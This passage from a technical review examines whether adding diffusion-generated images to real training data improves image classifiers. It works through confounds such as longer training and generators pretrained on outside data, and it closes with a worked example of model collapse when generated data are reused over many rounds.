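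On the two CIFAR data sets, gains tended to be larger where there was more room for improvement. This fits Kua and Song's proof that a network cannot gain more than its excess risk. The results fit less well with the idea that a diffusion model mainly passes on the assumptions of convolutional networks, such as locality. If so, a convolutional classifier should have the least to learn from the samples, but ConvNeXt-V2, which is convolutional, gained the most.

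The pattern reversed on DermaMNIST, the set of skin-lesion images, where ResNet-18 gained 4.5 points and the weaker networks lost accuracy. Kua and Song added equal numbers of generated images from each class, although one class makes up two thirds of the test set. The changed proportions cannot explain the losses, because adding randomly transformed real images in the same equal numbers raised the accuracy of all four networks. Some of the smaller losses may be chance, because the test set has only 2,005 images and each accuracy has a standard error of about one point.

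### Detected distance from the real data

Kua and Song compared their classifiers' error rates on real test images and on newly generated ones to see how far each generator was from the real data. The largest gap across 36 classifiers gives an estimated lower bound on the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions.

On CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.77 for the VAE, 0.10 for the DDPM, 0.06 for flow matching and 0.03 for the VP-SDE. A gap of 0.77 means at least one classifier mislabelled more than three quarters of the VAE's images. Adding one VAE image per real image barely changed the accuracy of ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2, and lowered ResNet-18's from 94.85 to 93.38 per cent. So enlarging the training set does not help by itself, and the added images must be recognisable examples of their classes.

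Generators with a larger gap tended to help less on five of the six data sets. The exception was Fashion-MNIST, where all four generators had similar gaps. The relation is loose even on CIFAR-10, where the DDPM had the largest gap and the worst Fréchet Inception Distance of the three better generators. With eight generated images per real one, it still gave the best or equal best accuracy with every classifier. Part of the overall relation may also be an artefact, because Kua and Song calculated the gaps and the gains from some of the same test errors. They also trained each generator only once, so a poor result could be due to an unlucky run rather than a bad method.

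On MNIST, the VAE had the worst Fréchet Inception Distance, 20.9 against 8.0 or less for the others. But its gap was only 0.03, and when one generated image was added for each real one, every classifier was more accurate with the VAE's images than with the DDPM's. Blurred digits with the right labels seem to do less harm than sharp digits that sometimes look like a different number.

Wang and colleagues trained a network to detect generated CIFAR-10 images, and its results imply a total variation of nearly 1, far above most of these gaps. In their tests on larger images, detectors were right more than 90 per cent of the time even when given only small patches of pictures from Stable Diffusion.

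The two results are compatible because a detector can use differences that do not affect the class a classifier assigns. Together they support a weak form of the manifold explanation, in which samples need to be close to the right surface and carry the right label, but their exact distribution matters less. The bias-variance explanation predicts the same thing, however, since only errors that pull the classifier towards wrong answers add to its bias.

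### Less real data

Kua and Song also repeated the experiment on fractions of each training set, retraining the generator on each smaller set. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with one image added for each real one. "Transformed" images are real images altered by random crops, flips and changes such as rotation or colour shifts.

| Real images | ResNet-18, real only | With VP-SDE images | With transformed images | ViT, real only | With VP-SDE images | With transformed images |
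|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 84.20 | 86.26 | 87.25 | 69.74 | 74.97 | 72.45 |
| 18,000 | 90.24 | 90.90 | 91.35 | 77.44 | 81.26 | 78.91 |
| 27,000 | 92.50 | 92.61 | 93.36 | 81.29 | 85.02 | 82.99 |
| 36,000 | 93.76 | 93.54 | 94.24 | 83.84 | 87.29 | 85.53 |
| 45,000 | 94.85 | 94.44 | 95.11 | 85.44 | 89.09 | 87.60 |

For ResNet-18, generated images helped when real images were scarce and hurt slightly when real images were plentiful. We would expect this if generated images reduce variance but add some bias, because variance shrinks as real data accumulate.

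Room for improvement does not fully explain the gains, though. With 9,000 real images, ResNet-18 had an error rate of 15.8 per cent and gained 2.1 points from generated images. With 45,000, ViT had a slightly lower error rate, 14.6 per cent, but gained 3.7 points. The transformer evidently lacks something that the generated images supply. Transformed real images worked better than generated ones for ResNet-18 at every dataset size, while generated images worked better for ViT.

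A smaller training set also makes the generator worse. On CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 gained 9.5 points from VP-SDE images with 45,000 real images but only 2.4 points with 9,000. The detected gap for that generator rose from 0.08 to 0.31 with the smaller set. When real data is scarce, a classifier has more need of generated images, but those images are also worse, and which effect is stronger depends on the task. Some of the decline in the generator may come from shorter training, because Kua and Song kept the number of passes fixed, so a generator with fewer images took fewer steps.

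### The confound of longer training

A similar problem affects the classifiers. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so adding eight generated images per real one meant nine times as many optimisation steps as with real data alone. An undertrained network would improve with that much extra training, whatever images were used. ConvNeXt-V2, at 41.92 per cent on CIFAR-100, may well have been undertrained.

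The study does not include the cleanest check, which would be to train on the real images alone for nine times as long. In one of its two partial checks, adding VAE images at a mixing ratio of 1 doubled the number of training steps but brought almost no gain on CIFAR-10. Longer training was therefore not enough to improve a network if the extra images were bad, though the bad images may have cancelled a real benefit from the extra steps.

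The transformed images are the more informative check because they match the generated ones in number and class proportions and lead to the same number of steps. Kua and Song conclude that transformed images produce most of the improvement where gains are largest. The share was smaller with one added image per real one. For the three weaker networks on the two CIFAR data sets, transformed images achieved 47 to 74 per cent of the gain from the best generator. The remainder, 0.8 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 to 4.9 on CIFAR-100, is a fairer estimate of the generator's own contribution than the full gain.

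Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, although they did not set out to. For ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, they fixed the number of training steps instead of the number of passes through the data. Every classifier trained on between 13,000 and 260,000 images took 120,000 steps, so extra steps cannot explain the gains from adding generated images. With 26,000 real images, a ResNet-50 reached 62.78 per cent accuracy. Adding one generated image per real image raised this to 66.96 per cent, and adding five raised it to 70.07. A vision transformer rose from 27.59 per cent to 30.31 with one generated image per real image, and to 32.78 with five.

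Training length might still explain the gain in another way, because it determines how often the network sees each real image. In 120,000 steps with batches of 192 images, a network trained only on the 26,000 real images sees each one about 890 times. Adding five generated images per real one reduces this to about 150. If 890 repetitions led the network to memorise its training set, stopping earlier might have raised accuracy without any generated images. With 130,000 real images, which the network saw about 180 times each, adding the same number of generated images raised accuracy by only 0.71 points. The experiment therefore shows that training on varied samples works better than repeating the same real images hundreds of times, which supports regularisation in general. It does not show whether generated samples do more than another regulariser would.

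### Generated images on top of ordinary augmentation

If generated images mainly act as a regulariser, they should help less when the classifier already has another one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with and without standard augmentation, which randomly crops and flips each image every time it is used in training. They compared images from an early convolutional GAN, a much stronger GAN called StyleGAN2-ADA, and EDM, a leading diffusion model. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with 50,000 real images in its training set.

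| Generator | Standard augmentation | No generated images | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GAN | No | 85.76 | 86.80 | 87.83 | 86.47 |
| Early GAN | Yes | 94.40 | 93.92 | 93.41 | 92.60 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | No | 85.76 | 90.22 | 91.33 | 91.38 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | Yes | 94.40 | 94.68 | 94.46 | 94.12 |
| EDM | No | 85.76 | 92.80 | 94.87 | 96.28 |
| EDM | Yes | 94.40 | 96.15 | 96.74 | 97.50 |

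The early GAN's images helped a classifier that had no other protection against overfitting and harmed one that did. The images had the same errors in both cases, so the difference came from how much variance was left to remove. This is some of the clearest evidence for the bias-variance explanation. The earlier example of estimating a mean is similar, in that a generator that shrinks the estimate improves a plain average but worsens one that has already been shrunk.

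EDM is harder to explain in this way. Adding a million of its images to training that already used standard augmentation removed more than half of the remaining errors. Some of this gain may again come from longer training, because Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of passes at 100, so the largest training set needed 21 times as many steps as the original. But training with the early GAN's images took just as many steps and lowered accuracy, so image quality clearly matters too. EDM's images must provide some variation that crops and flips do not. A generator that captures the surface on which real images lie would provide it, since it can change an animal's pose or background as well as its position in the frame.

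Wang and colleagues compared augmentation methods for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Without any augmentation, its accuracy was 85.00 per cent. Random flips raised it to 89.04, random crops to 89.90, and one EDM image per real image to 90.53. They present this as evidence that generated images are better than any single traditional method. In their other experiments, however, crops and flips together gave 93.42 per cent without requiring a trained generator. Adding one EDM image per real image to that combination gave 95.35 per cent, and adding five gave 96.42.

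These gains conflict with the losses that Kua and Song found for ResNet-18, which they also trained with crops and flips. At two generated images per real one, Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained 1.75 points with EDM images, while Kua and Song's lost 0.29 with VP-SDE images. A better generator could explain the difference, but the reported Fréchet Inception Distances do not establish this. Kua and Song acknowledge that their DDPM, with a distance of 11.0, is well behind a carefully tuned one at about 3.2. However, Wang and colleagues found clear gains using their own EDM images with a distance of 8.33, which falls between the scores of Kua and Song's diffusion models.

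None of these experiments compared the generator with plain noise injection, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from smoothing that Gaussian noise would also provide.

### How many generated images equal one real image?

Wang and colleagues added real images to some training sets and generated images to others, then compared the results. They retrained the generator for each starting size of the training set. The last column shows how many generated images it took to match the accuracy reached by adding real ones.

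| Data set | Real images at the start | Real images added | Resulting accuracy | Generated images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 500 | 40.83% | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 83.56% | About 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 93.42% | About 50,000 |
| BloodMNIST | 1,200 | 1,200 | 94.55% | About 2,400 |
| BloodMNIST | 6,000 | 6,000 | 97.83% | 6,000 to 12,000 |
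| ImageNet-100 | 26,000 | 13,000 | 70.73% | More than 130,000 |

For small, simple images, doubling the real data helped about as much as adding two generated images per real one. Wang and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, but it predicts individual cases poorly. For 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, it predicts that adding about 0.8 generated images per real one would match doubling the real data, whereas the measured figure is about 2.

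As more generated images are added, it takes more of them to match the benefit of each real image. When the training set began with 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images, adding 10,000 more real images raised accuracy to 87.29 per cent, while adding 25,000 generated images raised it to only 86.17 per cent. The idea of an equivalent sample size, from particle physics, predicts these diminishing returns.

On ImageNet-100, 130,000 generated images helped a ResNet-50 slightly less than 13,000 real ones did. Images in this dataset are larger and more varied, and many of the generated ones were visibly distorted. At 3.5 seconds per image, generating 130,000 would take a graphics processor about five days.

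In the smallest CIFAR-10 experiment, a generator trained on 500 images, 50 per class, produced cats and dogs that people could hardly recognise. Adding five generated images for each real one still raised the classifier's accuracy from 33.17 to 44.58 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator's strong built-in assumptions let it capture some general features, such as the outline of a horse or the texture of a frog's skin. Other explanations fit the result equally well. Samples this crude could work like heavy noise, and the classifier also took six times as many training steps, which could itself have raised accuracy.

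### The confound of outside data

Many influential studies of generated training images use open-set augmentation, so their gains may come from knowledge of outside collections. Kua and Song point to two studies that tested this, by Burg and colleagues (2023) and Geng and colleagues (2024). Both compared generated images with real ones retrieved from the generator's pretraining data, and the retrieved images were as good or better on benchmarks of natural photographs.

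Wang and colleagues show that outside data can have a large effect. A ResNet-50 trained on 6,500 ImageNet-100 images reached an accuracy of 26.07 per cent. Adding ten generated images per real one raised this to 36.61 per cent when the generator was trained only on the same 6,500 images, and to 64.78 per cent when the generator was Stable Diffusion 3. Nearly three quarters of the larger gain therefore depended on using a generator that had learned from other images.

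A generator's outside knowledge helps only if it suits the task. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adding one image from an older version of Stable Diffusion for each real image raised accuracy by 0.69 points, while adding images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 raised it by 1.93. The older model's images matched the data less well, for example by showing the inside of a ship instead of the outside. Stable Diffusion 3 could not produce usable images of blood cells because it had learned little about what the names of the cell types mean.

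The same confound affects both image experiments by Shidani and colleagues, because the generator was trained on real images that were not used to train the downstream model. In the first experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, while the generator, a diffusion model, was trained on a much larger separate set. Accuracy kept rising as they added images from a good generator. With noisier images, the gains levelled off or turned into losses. The effects also differed between classes, probably because the generator had learned some classes better than others, although the results for single classes were noisy.

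In the second experiment, which is closer to a practical application, researchers trained a network to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using about 4,500 image slices from 100 scans. They trained a diffusion model on the remaining scans from the same source and added between 0.25 and 8 generated slices per real one to the network's training data. The error on held-out scans fell until there were about two generated slices per real one, then rose. Adding more real scans instead kept lowering the error.

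The researchers also stopped the sampling process early, which left noise in the generated slices. The error again fell and then rose, but the rise was steeper and the best ratio was lower. This supports the bias-variance explanation, since a worse generator adds more bias and so should get less weight. It is also some evidence that noise did not cause the gain, because slices with extra noise were less useful than clean ones. But there may have been too much noise, and the researchers did not test small amounts of it on the real slices.

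The curve does not show where the best ratio would lie without outside data. A generator trained only on the 100 scans would probably be less accurate, which would lower the best ratio, and its errors would be related to those in the real training data. The best ratio also varies between tasks. Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 was still gaining accuracy at 20 EDM images per real one.

### Omitted rare cases

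Generated images can also harm a model by leaving out unusual examples. Wang, Schmedding and Huber blamed this error most when classifiers trained only on generated images did badly. In closed-set augmentation the rare real examples stay in the training set, but they make up a smaller share of it. Suppose 1 per cent of real images are unusual, such as cars in the sea, and the generator never produces one. If four generated images are added for each real one and all are simply pooled, the unusual kind makes up only 0.2 per cent of the enlarged set. A network with plenty of capacity may still learn these images, but one that cannot fit everything will favour the common cases.

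Overall gains like those in the tables above can hide this damage. If a classifier got every one of those unusual images wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, and a gain of two points on ordinary images would more than offset the loss.

Wang and colleagues found signs that their generated images were less varied than real ones. They measured how widely the images of each ImageNet-100 class were spread in the features of a pretrained network. The spread was 2.09 for real images and 1.17 for generated ones. They suggest that this is why adding more and more generated images helps so little. However, they sampled with guidance, which pushes each image towards its class and usually makes samples clearer but less varied. Some of the missing variety may therefore come from the sampling method rather than from what the generator learned.

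According to Kua and Song, An and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by using better sampling to bring the generated images closer to the real distribution, and by giving those images different weights in training.

### Repeated rounds of training on generated data

The experiments described so far involve a single round, in which a generator learns from real images and a classifier learns from both the real and generated images. The danger is greater when each generator's output becomes the training data for the next. Shidani and colleagues summarise studies of this process from 2023 and 2024, including one of language models by Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf. The studies found that the quality or variety of the output declines over successive rounds unless enough fresh real data is added. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

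The earlier example of 20 real points in ten dimensions shows why it matters whether one keeps the old data. The average of the real points has an expected squared error of 0.5. In each round, a generator draws 20 new points around the current estimate, with the same scatter as the real ones. There are three ways to form the next training set:

- Replace: use only the 20 newest points.
- Accumulate: keep all earlier points, real and generated, and add the new ones.
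- Keep the real data: combine the 20 real points with the 20 newest generated ones.

| Rounds | Replace | Accumulate | Keep the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 25.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.82 | 0.67 |

If each round replaces the data, it adds a fresh error of 0.5 and nothing pulls the estimate back. If the data accumulate, the new points make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. After k rounds the error is

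0.5 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(k + 1)²),

which never exceeds 0.82. The real points eventually become a tiny fraction of the accumulated data, but they still prevent the estimate from drifting away without limit.

The variance behaves similarly. Suppose the generator also estimates it, as the average squared distance from the mean. With 20 points, this estimate is on average 5 per cent too small. If each round's data replace the previous round's, the variance therefore shrinks by an average of 5 per cent a round, and only about 8 per cent of it remains after 50 rounds. If the data accumulate, about 97 per cent of the first estimate remains, however many rounds follow.

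Rare cases can disappear even sooner. A kind of image that makes up 2 per cent of the data has a 13 per cent chance of being absent from 100 random samples. If generated samples replace the earlier training data, the next generator then has no examples of that kind to learn from.

Studies of real generators broadly agree with this picture. Shidani and colleagues report that Bertrand and colleagues (2024) and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that repeated training on a mix of real and generated data stays stable if the first generator is accurate and the share of real data is high enough. The simple example needs no minimum share, but its generators reproduce their training data without systematic error. A neural network that distorts its data a little in every round can drift further.

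None of the three methods improves on the original error of 0.5, because this generator adds no useful assumption.
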